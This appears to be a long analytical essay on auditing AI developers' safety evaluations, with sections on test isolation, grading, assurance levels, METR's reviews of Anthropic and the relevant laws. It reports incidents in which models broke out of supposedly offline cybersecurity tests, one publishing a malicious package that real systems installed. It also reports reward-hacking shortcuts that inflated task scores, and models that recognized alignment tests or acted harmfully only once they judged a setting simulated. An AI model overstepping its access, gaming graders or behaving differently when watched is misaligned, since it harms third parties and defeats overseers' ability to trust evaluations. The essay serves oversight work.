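Staff can also inflate a model's score by adjusting their prompts to the same tasks they later score it on. The Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes and suggests, as a rule of thumb, holding back 20 to 30% of the tasks for the final score. The auditor can check who opened the held-back tasks and when.

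The objective on reporting all runs is meant to prevent a company from publishing only the results that suit it. A company trying to show that a model is safe may want low scores, unlike one advertising a model, and could run the hacking test five times and publish only the lowest result. The auditor would start from the developer's list of runs, which could be incomplete, like the payroll processor's list of leavers. Records of computing use would provide a partial check, because a run missing from the list would still have used processors.

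A written power to delay a release is hard to test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard under which developers would state how long they allowed for interpreting the results before release and whether anyone notably disagreed. An auditor could verify both. However, if nobody delayed a release during the period, the auditor could confirm only that the safety lead's signature was necessary, not whether the lead would have withheld it a day before a planned launch.

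The opinion in a Type II report might then read as follows:

> In our opinion, in all material respects, the description presents the evaluation process that the developer used for models A, B and C during the year; the controls were suitably designed and operated effectively; and the published scores follow from the recorded runs under the stated rules. We give no opinion on whether the tests can detect every dangerous capability or whether the models are safe.

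A Type I report would suit a developer that has just set up its process, but it would not support any published score.

### The tests that were supposed to be offline

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, the model's task was to retrieve secret information from a fictional target. The prompts said the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. In the case that worries Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, and 15 real systems installed it.

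All four tests came from one outside partner. The first account, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), identifies the partner as Irregular. It blames a misunderstanding between the two companies and says neither knew about the open connection until Anthropic searched its records.

The failed control was the isolation of the test environments. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on the configuration of the environment itself and needed more safeguards, including monitoring that could intervene in real time and a process for verifying that the environment was sealed. It watched some high-risk tests live, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

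Suppose an auditor had issued a Type I report as of March 31, 2026, an invented date. The auditor would have asked what stops a test from starting while the connection is open. By Anthropic's account, the main protection was that somebody had configured the environment correctly, so the auditor should have found the design unsuitable. That finding would have come after one incident in January but before the three that Anthropic dates to April or later. The weakness is easier to see in hindsight, however. Anthropic noted in July that an exercise with only fictional companies may appear low-risk, and an auditor might have thought so too.

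An audit could also have missed the problem because of the partner's role. Irregular would count as a subservice organization, and if Anthropic had carved it out of the report, the auditor would not have tested Irregular's isolation controls. For a control this important, the auditor should also examine the partner's environments, or the developer should check them itself.

A Type II report for the first half of 2026 could have shown the control failing in practice if the auditor had sampled test environments instead of transcripts. In its first review, Anthropic searched 141,006 runs and found six that led to break-ins, so a random sample of 25 transcripts would have had only about a 0.1% chance of including one of them. Trying to reach an outside address from each sampled environment would have been far more likely to reveal the failure, because the connection was open whether or not a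 model had used it.

The first search also missed some transcripts. Anthropic found them in August while assembling material for METR, and they included the fourth incident. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as severe. An auditor who drew a sample from the original list could not have selected the missing transcripts.

Some outside partners test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards, and Anthropic has since asked them to verify isolation before every evaluation, confirm that each task is solvable, state what is in scope, and monitor the model while it works. An auditor could test these controls fairly easily for a later Type II report if partners keep a record of each run.

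Neither type of report would have explained why the models behaved as they did. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, which is roughly a model's failure to act as its developer intends. In September, after more analysis, it concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way about whether their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. An auditor could have reported the open connection without choosing between these explanations.

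### Few releases, many answers

The payroll processor had 80 leavers in a year, but an AI developer may release only a few major models, so the auditor should test the controls for every release. Even then, past success is weak evidence about the next release. By the sampling formula used for the leavers, four releases without a failure show only that the process's failure rate is below 53%, at 95% confidence.

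An annual report would also reach readers late. If the developer released a model in February, a report for the calendar year would appear about a year later, when many customers might already have moved to its successor. A Type II report for each major release, covering the weeks from the start of testing to the launch, would be more useful. Such a short period would be less of a weakness than it is in SOC 2, because all the important steps for one model happen within those weeks and the auditor could test every one. A separate annual report could cover smaller updates and models that the developer uses only internally.

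Sampling is still useful for the many answers within a release, but less so when the score is near a threshold. Suppose the invented developer's model solved 110 of the 200 hacking tasks, or 55%. If the auditor re-graded 60 answers and agreed with every grade, they could be 95% confident that at most eight of the remaining 140 grades were wrong. If all eight were solutions wrongly marked as failures, the correct score would be 59%, just below the 60% threshold. With so small a margin, the auditor should re-grade all 200 answers.

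### What counts as an error

A single check can show whether IT closed a leaver's account on time, but a model may solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next. In one of the Anthropic incidents, an internal research model stopped its attack when it identified its target as real. When Anthropic restarted the model from points in the same transcript, it continued the attack in most of the new runs. An auditor who saw only the original run would have judged the model too favorably.

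If an auditor re-ran the invented hacking test and the model solved 116 tasks instead of 110, neither count would be wrong. The criteria have to allow for this variation when they define a misstatement. A workable rule might be that a score is misstated if it does not follow from the logs under the developer's written rules, or if a fair re-run differs from it by more than chance would explain. The misstatement would be material if it could plausibly change what the developer does under its framework. An error of three percentage points could determine whether a model that scored 58% is released, but hardly matters for one that scored 20%.

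The score is uncertain even when nobody has made a mistake. If the 200 tasks are a random sample of the hacking problems the developer cares about, a result of 55% has a 95% confidence interval of about 48% to 62%, which includes the threshold. A developer that reports only "below the threshold" leaves out this uncertainty, which its readers need to know about. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published statistical guidance on this kind of uncertainty in February 2026, using results from 22 models on three benchmarks.

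The criteria also have to define "solves". A model with a 20% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten. Attackers can often try again, so the higher figure may be closer to the real risk for hacking. OpenAI recommends reporting the expected cost of each success where possible, because a low success rate can still be dangerous if attempts are cheap.

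Grading can make an even bigger difference. METR's tests initially suggested that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take people roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers found that the model had exploited shortcuts in some tasks instead of doing the intended work. According to OpenAI, excluding those successes reduced the estimate to about six hours. Both figures came from the same runs, so an auditor who only checked the arithmetic could have accepted either. The written rules therefore have to define cheating in advance.

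### Models that recognize a test

People may work more carefully while an auditor is watching, which is one reason auditors look at records from before they arrived. An AI model may likewise behave differently when it recognizes a test, but before release there is little or no record of ordinary use to compare with its test results.

Recent models recognize some tests. OpenAI describes an evaluation in which Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, checked whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when high scores might lead to restrictions on it. The model answered correctly, but in 52% of those samples its written reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected a test of its alignment. None of the comparison cases showed such signs. This makes the good result less reassuring, although it does not prove that recognizing the test changed the model's behavior.

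A lack of such signs would not be conclusive either because, as the Network notes, a model may recognize a test without mentioning it. Anthropic had a related problem when it recreated the Mythos 5 incident. Newer models took harmful actions less often than Mythos 5, and only after stating that the environment was simulated. They were right, so Anthropic is cautious about using the results to infer how they would behave in the real world.

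An auditor could require the developer to look for signs that the model recognizes it is being tested, report how often they appear and explain how this recognition affects the result. The auditor could not responsibly conclude that recognition had no effect, since nobody has a reliable way to measure recognition that a model does not express. The auditor's opinion should state this limit, at least for tests of how a model tends to behave.

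### Brown's three gaps

Brown sees three gaps in applying ISAE 3000 to AI. Practitioners lack agreed technical criteria, as the DSA audits showed. They also need new guidance on applying assurance concepts such as materiality and sufficient evidence to systems whose outputs vary. Finally, few practitioners have both assurance skills and the technical skills to judge an AI system's behavior.

For systems whose outputs vary, Brown asks how many outputs make a sufficient sample and how measurement uncertainty should affect judgments about material misstatement. The rule suggested above for the hacking test would partly answer these questions for one developer. Another developer could reasonably choose a different rule, and readers would struggle to compare their reports until a standard setter picked a single rule.

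The gap in competence affects some of the eight objectives much more than others. An accountant could check time stamps, signatures and lists of changes with little help, but would need a specialist to judge elicitation and much of the grading. Richard Jackson of the accounting firm EY told the Journal of Accountancy that auditors and IT professionals should work side by side on such engagements. That would help with isolation, but someone who is good at testing network controls may not know how to get the best hacking performance out of a language model. The accountant who signs the opinion would also need to know enough to question the specialist. Brown wants new training and credentials that combine the two sets of skills, and his firm already sells one such certification.

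### Which published standards could serve as criteria?

Several organizations have published guidance on AI evaluations since 2025. None of these documents yet seems to meet all five of the IAASB's tests for suitable criteria on its own, because each covers only some kinds of evaluation or leaves too much to the evaluator's judgment.

STREAM, the reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues propose, would be the easiest to audit. It consists mostly of questions about whether a developer's report contains particular information, such as the number of runs, and two auditors would probably answer most of them the same way. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) assessed three developers' reports from spring 2025 against it, so outsiders can apply it. But its first version covers only chemical and biological benchmarks, and McCaslin and colleagues say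 that it addresses the quality of reporting, not of the tests. Some members of the group work for METR and SecureBio, which test models themselves, but the group also consulted 23 experts from government, industry and elsewhere.

The Network says more about how to run a test. Some of its advice would make good criteria, such as keeping full logs and not looking at the final tasks while adjusting prompts. Other advice only asks evaluators to "consider" something, which they could do without changing anything. The guide also doesn't cover tests of agents, safeguards or a model's tendencies, or how to interpret results. It would not cover the hacking tests in the Anthropic incidents. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that members were still raising open questions about testing agents when they met in July.

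NIST may eventually have the strongest claim, because it could qualify as the kind of expert body whose criteria the IAASB presumes to be suitable. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft from January 2026, covers both language models and agents but calls its practices preliminary and voluntary. A second draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), followed on November 24 and is open for comment until February 22. Uplift studies measure how much a model helps people do something, compared with tools they already have. ANSI (2026) describes a NIST framework from August that helps organizations build customized evaluations. Customization may make each evaluation more relevant, but it makes the results harder to compare.

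The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a more demanding goal. As the Network notes, it requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity (the result is sound on its own terms), external validity (it applies outside the test) and reproducibility (it comes out the same when someone repeats the test). These are the right requirements, but they need measures and limits before two auditors could apply them consistently.

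The table shows how far the published guidance would help with each of the eight objectives.

| Objective | What an auditor could borrow | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Released model is the tested one | McCaslin and colleagues ask for the exact version tested | A required match with the released version |
| Thresholds come first | The Network recommends preregistration | A way to judge the threshold itself |
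| Adequate effort | The Network asks for records of every setting that staff tried | A minimum level of effort |
| All runs reported | The Network asks evaluators to keep full logs | A check that the list of runs is complete |
| Grading checked | The Network asks evaluators to compare automated grades with human ones | An acceptable error rate |
| Isolation | Anthropic asks partners to verify it before every evaluation | A standard from a body other than a developer |
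| Power to delay | McCaslin and colleagues ask how long staff had to interpret results | A test of the reviewers' authority |
| Retests after late changes | Little that applies directly | A rule on which changes count |

An auditor who accepted an engagement today would have to combine several of these documents and write the remaining criteria, or ask the developer to write them. ISAE 3000 allows this, but a developer that helps write the criteria has an interest in making them easy to meet.

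### How a sound process can produce an invalid test

Suppose the hypothetical developer meets all eight objectives. It set its threshold in advance, reported every run, checked the grading and released the same model it tested. The model solved 110 of 200 tasks, and the auditor gave a clean opinion.

Later, an engineer discovers that 40 of the tasks were impossible because a necessary file was missing. The model had solved 110 of the 160 solvable tasks, or 69%, well above the threshold. Re-running the test would not have revealed the fault, since the model would have failed the same 40 tasks again, and the graders were right to mark those answers as failures. OpenAI says that broken tasks are common enough for evaluators to treat them as a standard risk. The developer could add a control requiring someone to solve each task before it is used.

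A test can be invalid even if every task works. If all 200 tasks involve breaking into a single computer within an hour, the score may be weak evidence of whether a model can work its way through a company's network over three days. Evaluators call this a problem of construct validity, meaning that the test does not measure what it is supposed to. The auditor could truthfully confirm that the model scored 55%, but a customer who concluded that the model was little help to serious attackers could be badly wrong.

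Anthropic, for example, says its testing before release did not anticipate the incidents because it had never used a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its scope. Even with perfect controls over the tests Anthropic did run, this test would still have been missing. Anthropic has since added such a test, but it thinks other gaps are likely and says that building alignment tests that represent a model's behavior in actual use is an open research problem.

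Examining the system as well as the process would help. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, propose a framework that does both, with a report template that borrows from accounting. They tried the framework on a tool that labels business documents and on one that allocates housing assistance, and interviewed six experts about the framework. They do not try to show that a good process causes good results, which they say would require long-term studies in several fields. Both tools are much narrower than a general-purpose AI model, so it is unclear how well the framework would work on tests for dangerous capabilities.

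The developer could also add a ninth objective, requiring independent experts to review whether each test measures the intended risk before staff use it. An auditor could confirm that the experts did the review and that the developer answered their objections. But if the experts all missed the same weakness, the auditor would still issue a clean opinion even though the test was invalid.

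## Who could issue such a report, and how far could outsiders rely on it?

A joint team from an accounting firm and an AI evaluation group could combine the skills needed to give an opinion on an AI developer's evaluation process. Outsiders would still want to know what the developer let the team see, who paid for the work, and who would notice if it was poor.

### The candidates

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) compares six kinds of firm that could check whether a developer follows its own safety framework. The six are the three in the table plus consulting, security audit and law firms.

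| | Big Four accounting firms | AI evaluation groups, such as METR | Specialist AI auditors, such as BABL AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI expertise | Low | High | Medium |
| Risk management expertise | High | Medium | Medium |
| Experience of compliance reviews | High | Low | Medium |
| Public reputation | High | High | Medium |
| Ability to handle sensitive information | High | Medium | Low |

These ratings are the group's own judgments from May 2025. METR has since reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, so it would probably score higher for experience now. Specialist auditors mostly examine products that other companies build on AI models, and their usual clients need less security than a bank or a defense contractor.

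Independence is not one of the five criteria, but Homewood and colleagues recommend elsewhere that a developer choose a reviewer who sells it no other services. This could rule out an accounting firm that advises the developer, or an evaluation group that ran some of the tests under review. The Big Four may also not want the work, because there are few frontier developers and a mistake could damage a firm's reputation.

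The developer can assemble a joint team by hiring each firm separately, hiring a consortium, or hiring one firm that subcontracts to the others. The last option suits an assurance report best because one firm answers for the conclusion. But an accountant might then sign findings that only the specialist understands. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, acknowledge that a lead auditor could become a "front" for a subcontractor who does all the real work. They suggest making lead auditors sign their findings, a practice that research on financial audits has linked to better results.

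Both papers have co-authors from METR, and the second also has co-authors from AIUC, Apollo Research and the testing company UL Solutions. All four organizations could gain work if developers adopted the papers' proposals.

### Following a framework and having a good one

Homewood and colleagues distinguish between checking whether a developer did what its safety framework promises (a compliance review) and assessing whether those promises are enough to control the risk (an adequacy review).

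The hypothetical developer from the previous section promised extra safeguards for any model that solves 60% of its hacking tasks. A compliance reviewer could confirm that the developer added them when a model scored 63%. An adequacy reviewer would have to judge whether a model that solves 50% is already dangerous, a much harder question that most accountants could not answer.

Developers can also change their frameworks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for chemical and biological weapons. A reviewer would now check compliance with the new thresholds, and finding that the company complied would not show whether the changes were wise.

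Some promises are too vague to check. Homewood and colleagues quote a clause in Anthropic's 2025 framework under which the company "may also solicit external expert input" before it makes certain decisions. Anthropic could not break that promise, whatever it did. The reviewer therefore has to choose one of three ways to measure compliance:

- Grade each promise as the developer wrote it, which is cheap but leaves a lot to interpretation.
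- Turn the promises into objectives and controls, then test the controls, as in SOC 2.
- Rate the maturity of each process on a scale, for example from "reactive" to "optimized".

Their example of the second method concerns a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough. The objective is to keep the safety case accurate after release. The controls include two named monitors, a quarterly review of threats and a meeting after each release. A reviewer can easily check all of these, but the monitors could attend every meeting and still miss a flaw in the argument.

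The reviewer also needs evidence, which Homewood and colleagues sort into four types. For the hacking test, each type would show something different:

- **Structural:** An organization chart shows that the safety lead can block a release.
- **Procedural:** A release form shows that the lead signed.
- **Operational:** An interview reveals that the lead signed after managers had already announced the launch date.
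- **Technical:** The test logs show whether the score was right.

Technical evidence is the most persuasive kind for judging the score itself, but also the most dangerous to share, because it can reveal how the developer builds and protects its models. Homewood and colleagues offer three versions of a review for developers willing to accept different levels of cost and exposure.

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
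|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Big Four firm | Big Four firm and an evaluation group | Big Four firm and experts in several fields |
| Evidence | Structural | Structural and procedural, plus staff interviews | All four types |
| Yardstick | The framework as written | A few controls | A detailed set of controls |
| What the public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
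| What others receive | Nothing further | A summary, for key customers and governments | Detailed results, for the same groups |
| If the developer fails | No delay to any plans | Some delays until it complies in a few key areas | Some delays until it complies in a wider set of key areas |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Every year | Every year |

An outsider would learn less from the minimalist version than from a SOC 2 Type II report, because nobody tests whether the controls worked. Homewood and colleagues present it as a manageable first step, which is fair, but a developer could advertise it the way software vendors advertise a SOC 2 badge. The middle version is the minimum that an outsider should find useful.

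Even the comprehensive version is annual, but Homewood and colleagues also consider reviews tied to each release. They note that staff may behave better than usual when they expect a review. This is an advantage at a release, when careful work matters most. But a bad result could delay the launch, so developers are likely to resist such reviews.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose audits that are more demanding than a compliance review. Auditors would verify a developer's claims about safety and security and judge its systems and practices against outside standards. The proposal includes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves.

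| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can detect | What the auditor cannot detect | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, with access to models through an API and a few internal documents | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps in the documents | Capabilities that take skill to draw out, or differences between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
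| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with partial access to model internals, samples of logs, internal records and staff interviews | Negligence, cherry-picked results, and gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample, hidden training runs or sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, with full access to models and continuous monitoring | Most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception or compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
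| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, with tamper-evident logs, surprise inspections and several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The cost figures are loose estimates, but even the cheapest audit would cost at least three times as much as the most expensive typical SOC 2 Type II. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. In January 2026, they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible.

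Higher levels are partly a defense against what they call abstraction errors, in which someone examines one part of a company correctly but draws the wrong conclusion about the whole. Suppose the invented developer gets a clean report on model A, its public product. Its engineers meanwhile use model B, a stronger research version without the hacking safeguards, and let it work on the company's own servers. Every statement in the report may be true, but a reader would be wrong to conclude that the developer has hacking risks under control.

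An auditor can avoid this error only by finding out which other models exist and what they can access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a step in this direction. It describes a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally, where customers could not have tested them.

### Where a SOC 2-style report fits

A SOC 2-style report does not exactly match any of the four levels. For the records of an evaluation process, the model report in the previous section would resemble AAL-2. In one of Brundage and colleagues' sample conclusions for AAL-2, the auditor reproduces the developer's evaluations and confirms that the developer followed its release procedure, which is very close to what the model report would cover.

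For the model's behavior, however, the same report might not reach AAL-1. Even at that level, auditors run their own private tests for dangerous capabilities and try to get around the safeguards, while the model report relies mainly on the developer's tests.

SOC 2 provides "reasonable assurance", the higher of the IAASB's two levels, while AAL-1 provides "limited assurance", the name of the lower one. The SOC 2 auditor is more certain, but about a narrower subject, so the terms can mislead readers into thinking that a SOC 2 report supports stronger claims about a model than an AAL-1 audit does. Brundage and colleagues accept that an AAL-1 engagement would not count as an audit under some standards in other fields.

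Neither a SOC 2-style report nor an AAL-2 audit would offer much protection against a developer that set out to deceive its auditor. At AAL-2, auditors assume that the areas they sample are representative and that nobody is actively misleading them. Both would probably miss a training run that the developer kept out of its records.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the closest existing example of what such an auditor might do. The first, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), assessed Anthropic's argument that two of its models posed very little risk of sabotage. Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first audits at AAL-1.

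In its next review, METR was willing to disagree with Anthropic. It found in May 2026 that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). METR also published an updated review that anticipated changes to the report.

METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report separately, with very different access. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (October 2026) relied entirely on the internal version. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its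 monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic could have vetoed this review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR says it made only minor changes after Anthropic's feedback, none of which altered a conclusion. A company that keeps this power could still block the next review, and readers might never know that the review existed.

In November, METR published a much deeper study, with access to extensive internal data. The study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, most likely because AI was helping with the research. Its companion, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as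 of July 15 were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

The public saw much less than METR did because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers, which is plausible, since competitors would value details of how AI accelerates research. But the company could give the same reason for redacting evidence that embarrassed it, and an outsider could not tell the difference. METR partly made up for this by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

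*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example of what readers can miss. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public wording left out the uncertainty that mattered most near a threshold, though it was not exactly false.

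In these reviews, METR asks whether Anthropic's argument about risk is convincing, while a SOC 2 auditor asks whether particular procedures worked during a period. For the February report, METR considered, among other things, whether the information in it was adequate, but not whether Anthropic was right to leave out the non-public evidence behind the report. METR also gives a best guess where an accountant would give a standard form of opinion, so a reader learns more about the reasoning but can't easily compare one review with another.

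No licensing board or peer reviewer vouches for METR's work, so outsiders can rely on it as the published judgment of informed specialists. They have less reason to treat it as proof that Anthropic followed its own procedures, because METR did not set out to test that.

### Can an embedded evaluator be independent?

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access like that of employees. The evaluators would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

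Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has said that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would have to step aside, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants METR.

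The last objection is the most serious, because Anthropic can stop working with METR, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its regulator. However, METR disclosed the ties itself and has published findings that Anthropic cannot have welcomed, which is some evidence that the ties have not silenced it. An embedded evaluator could also learn things that an annual visitor would miss, such as a release that managers rushed. Anthropic could address part of the objection by signing a multi-year contract that guarantees METR access and gives Anthropic no veto over publication.

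### New criteria or a new kind of audit?

Brown and others who favor existing standards would keep ISAE 3000 and write the missing technical criteria. Accounting firms around the world already know how to use the standard, so a developer could commission a first report fairly soon, without waiting for a new profession. Even Brundage and colleagues borrow from accounting, for instance by citing IAASB and PCAOB standards to support their view that an auditor should draw adverse conclusions when a company withholds information without a good reason.

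Critics can reply that SOC 2 also had sound standards, but companies still chose narrow scopes, lenient auditors and modest commitments. If a developer never tested for a danger and so made no false statement about it, an attestation auditor may have nothing to object to. New criteria could also become outdated quickly. Brundage and colleagues warn that standards traditionally take years to update, while AI capabilities change within months.

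They therefore propose deeper access, continuous monitoring and auditors who choose their own tests. An auditor with deeper access depends less on the developer's word. Continuous monitoring would reveal when a developer relaxes a filter or gives a model a new tool, and the audit's conclusion would lapse automatically once its assumptions no longer held. Auditors who choose their own tests could look for dangers that the developer had ignored, and the developer could not train its models on those tests if the auditors kept them secret.

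Each of these demands has a drawback. Outsiders with deep access could leak or lose model weights. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020, although most third parties are not reviewers. If every auditor designs its own tests, readers will struggle to compare developers, as happened with the early DSA audits. Continuous monitoring also requires agreement on which changes are important enough to cancel a conclusion, and nobody has settled that yet.

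Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises a problem for both approaches. She considers auditing a valuable goal but worries that the discussion is getting ahead of the science. Companies do not make standardized claims about risk that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. She wants the evidence to be public so that people can develop standards without relying on judgments they can't inspect. Brundage and colleagues agree that companies should publish more, but think some details must stay confidential and outsiders need experts to interpret them.

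Cotra's objection is much stronger for claims about a model's motives than for claims about test records, which an auditor can already check.

The two approaches can also be combined. ISAE 3000 allows direct engagements, in which the practitioner does the measuring, and it does not prevent a developer from granting unusually deep access. An accounting firm could give an opinion on the evaluation records while an evaluation group ran its own tests and reported them separately. An assurance standard alone cannot settle the harder disagreements, which are about money and oversight.

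### Who pays, and who audits the auditors?

An auditor paid by the developer it reviews has the same conflict of interest as in SOC 2. Homewood and colleagues accept this risk for voluntary reviews and note that an auditor with a good reputation also has a reason to protect it. Having the developer pay is simple, and few developers would volunteer for a review by someone they had no say in choosing.

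Brundage and colleagues say an auditor's payment should never depend on the result, but they don't think this is enough, because the auditor may still hope for more work or continued access. They call for progress on alternatives by the end of 2026, and at AAL-3 they would require someone other than the developer to pay. For example, developers could pay into a common fund and let an independent body assign the auditors. This would work only if developers had to contribute, since those with the most to hide could otherwise stay out.

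There are also too few frontier developers for an auditor that worked only for them to meet the usual independence rules. In other fields, a client may count as a threat to independence when it provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. If all its clients paid equal fees, the auditor would need at least seven to keep each below 15%, and eleven to keep each below 10%. Large accounting firms would meet these limits easily because they have thousands of other clients, which is one of the best arguments for including them.

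Evaluation groups can depend on developers even when developers don't pay them large fees. METR says that its research uses access and tokens provided by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. A group that lost this support after a critical report would find its next study harder.

Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit oversight body modelled on the PCAOB. It would set standards for AI auditors, subject to government approval, and would inspect their work, fine them and revoke their accreditation. Much of its board would come from outside both AI companies and audit firms, to keep the industry from capturing it. Several governments might appoint board members, so that no single country controlled it.

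The Delve affair is a good argument for such a body, since the profession's own reviewers did not raise the alarm. But the PCAOB inspects a mature profession with detailed standards. An AI overseer would have to write the standards and compete with developers for inspectors who understand frontier models. Brundage and colleagues admit that passing the necessary laws may take time. Until then, they propose that philanthropists, investors, insurers and AI companies pay for public assessments of audit quality.

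Auditors may also refuse to examine the riskiest models for fear of a lawsuit, since an evaluation group has far less money than a major AI developer and might be unable to pay a claim. Brundage and colleagues suggest legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow best practices. Lawmakers would need to draft this carefully, because fear of liability also encourages auditors to be thorough.

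### What the law requires

Outside review is still mostly voluntary in the United States. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and, when they release a new model, disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer that involved outside evaluators little or not at all can comply by disclosing that. Lawmakers removed a third-party audit requirement from the bill before passing it in September 2025.

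The law requires developers to follow their published frameworks, so a breach has legal consequences. An auditor could therefore use a framework as the criteria for an assurance report, though a vague framework would be hard to audit.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with lawmakers on changes that brought it close to the California law. It is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. It also relies on published frameworks and incident reports and does not require an annual outside audit. According to Brundage and colleagues, both state laws fully cover information security and partly cover misuse and unintended behavior, but neither covers social harms such as emotional dependence on AI.

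Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, discusses a leaked draft bill from Anthropic that would replace significant parts of state law with federal rules. Mowshowitz does not think the bill is clearly better than passing nothing. Anthropic would be subject to the rules it was drafting, though Amodei replied that the company had argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one California passed.

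The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further on testing. The final version, from July 2025, commits developers that sign its safety chapter to use qualified independent evaluators for models that could pose systemic risks. Developers are exempt if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search properly and cannot find a suitable evaluator. Signing is voluntary, but developers can use the code to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. The evaluators mainly test the model, so their work does not provide an opinion on whether the developer's whole evaluation process operated as described.

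Virginia has been considering a different approach, and its study of independent verification organizations was due on November 1, 2026. Under this model, a government approves private organizations to check whether AI developers meet its safety goals. Brundage and colleagues mention similar proposals, in which the government sets an acceptable level of risk and private organizations work out how to achieve it. If developers could choose their verifier, they might prefer the most lenient one, as some companies do with SOC 2 auditors. The government would therefore need to inspect the verifiers' work and withdraw approval from those that did it badly.
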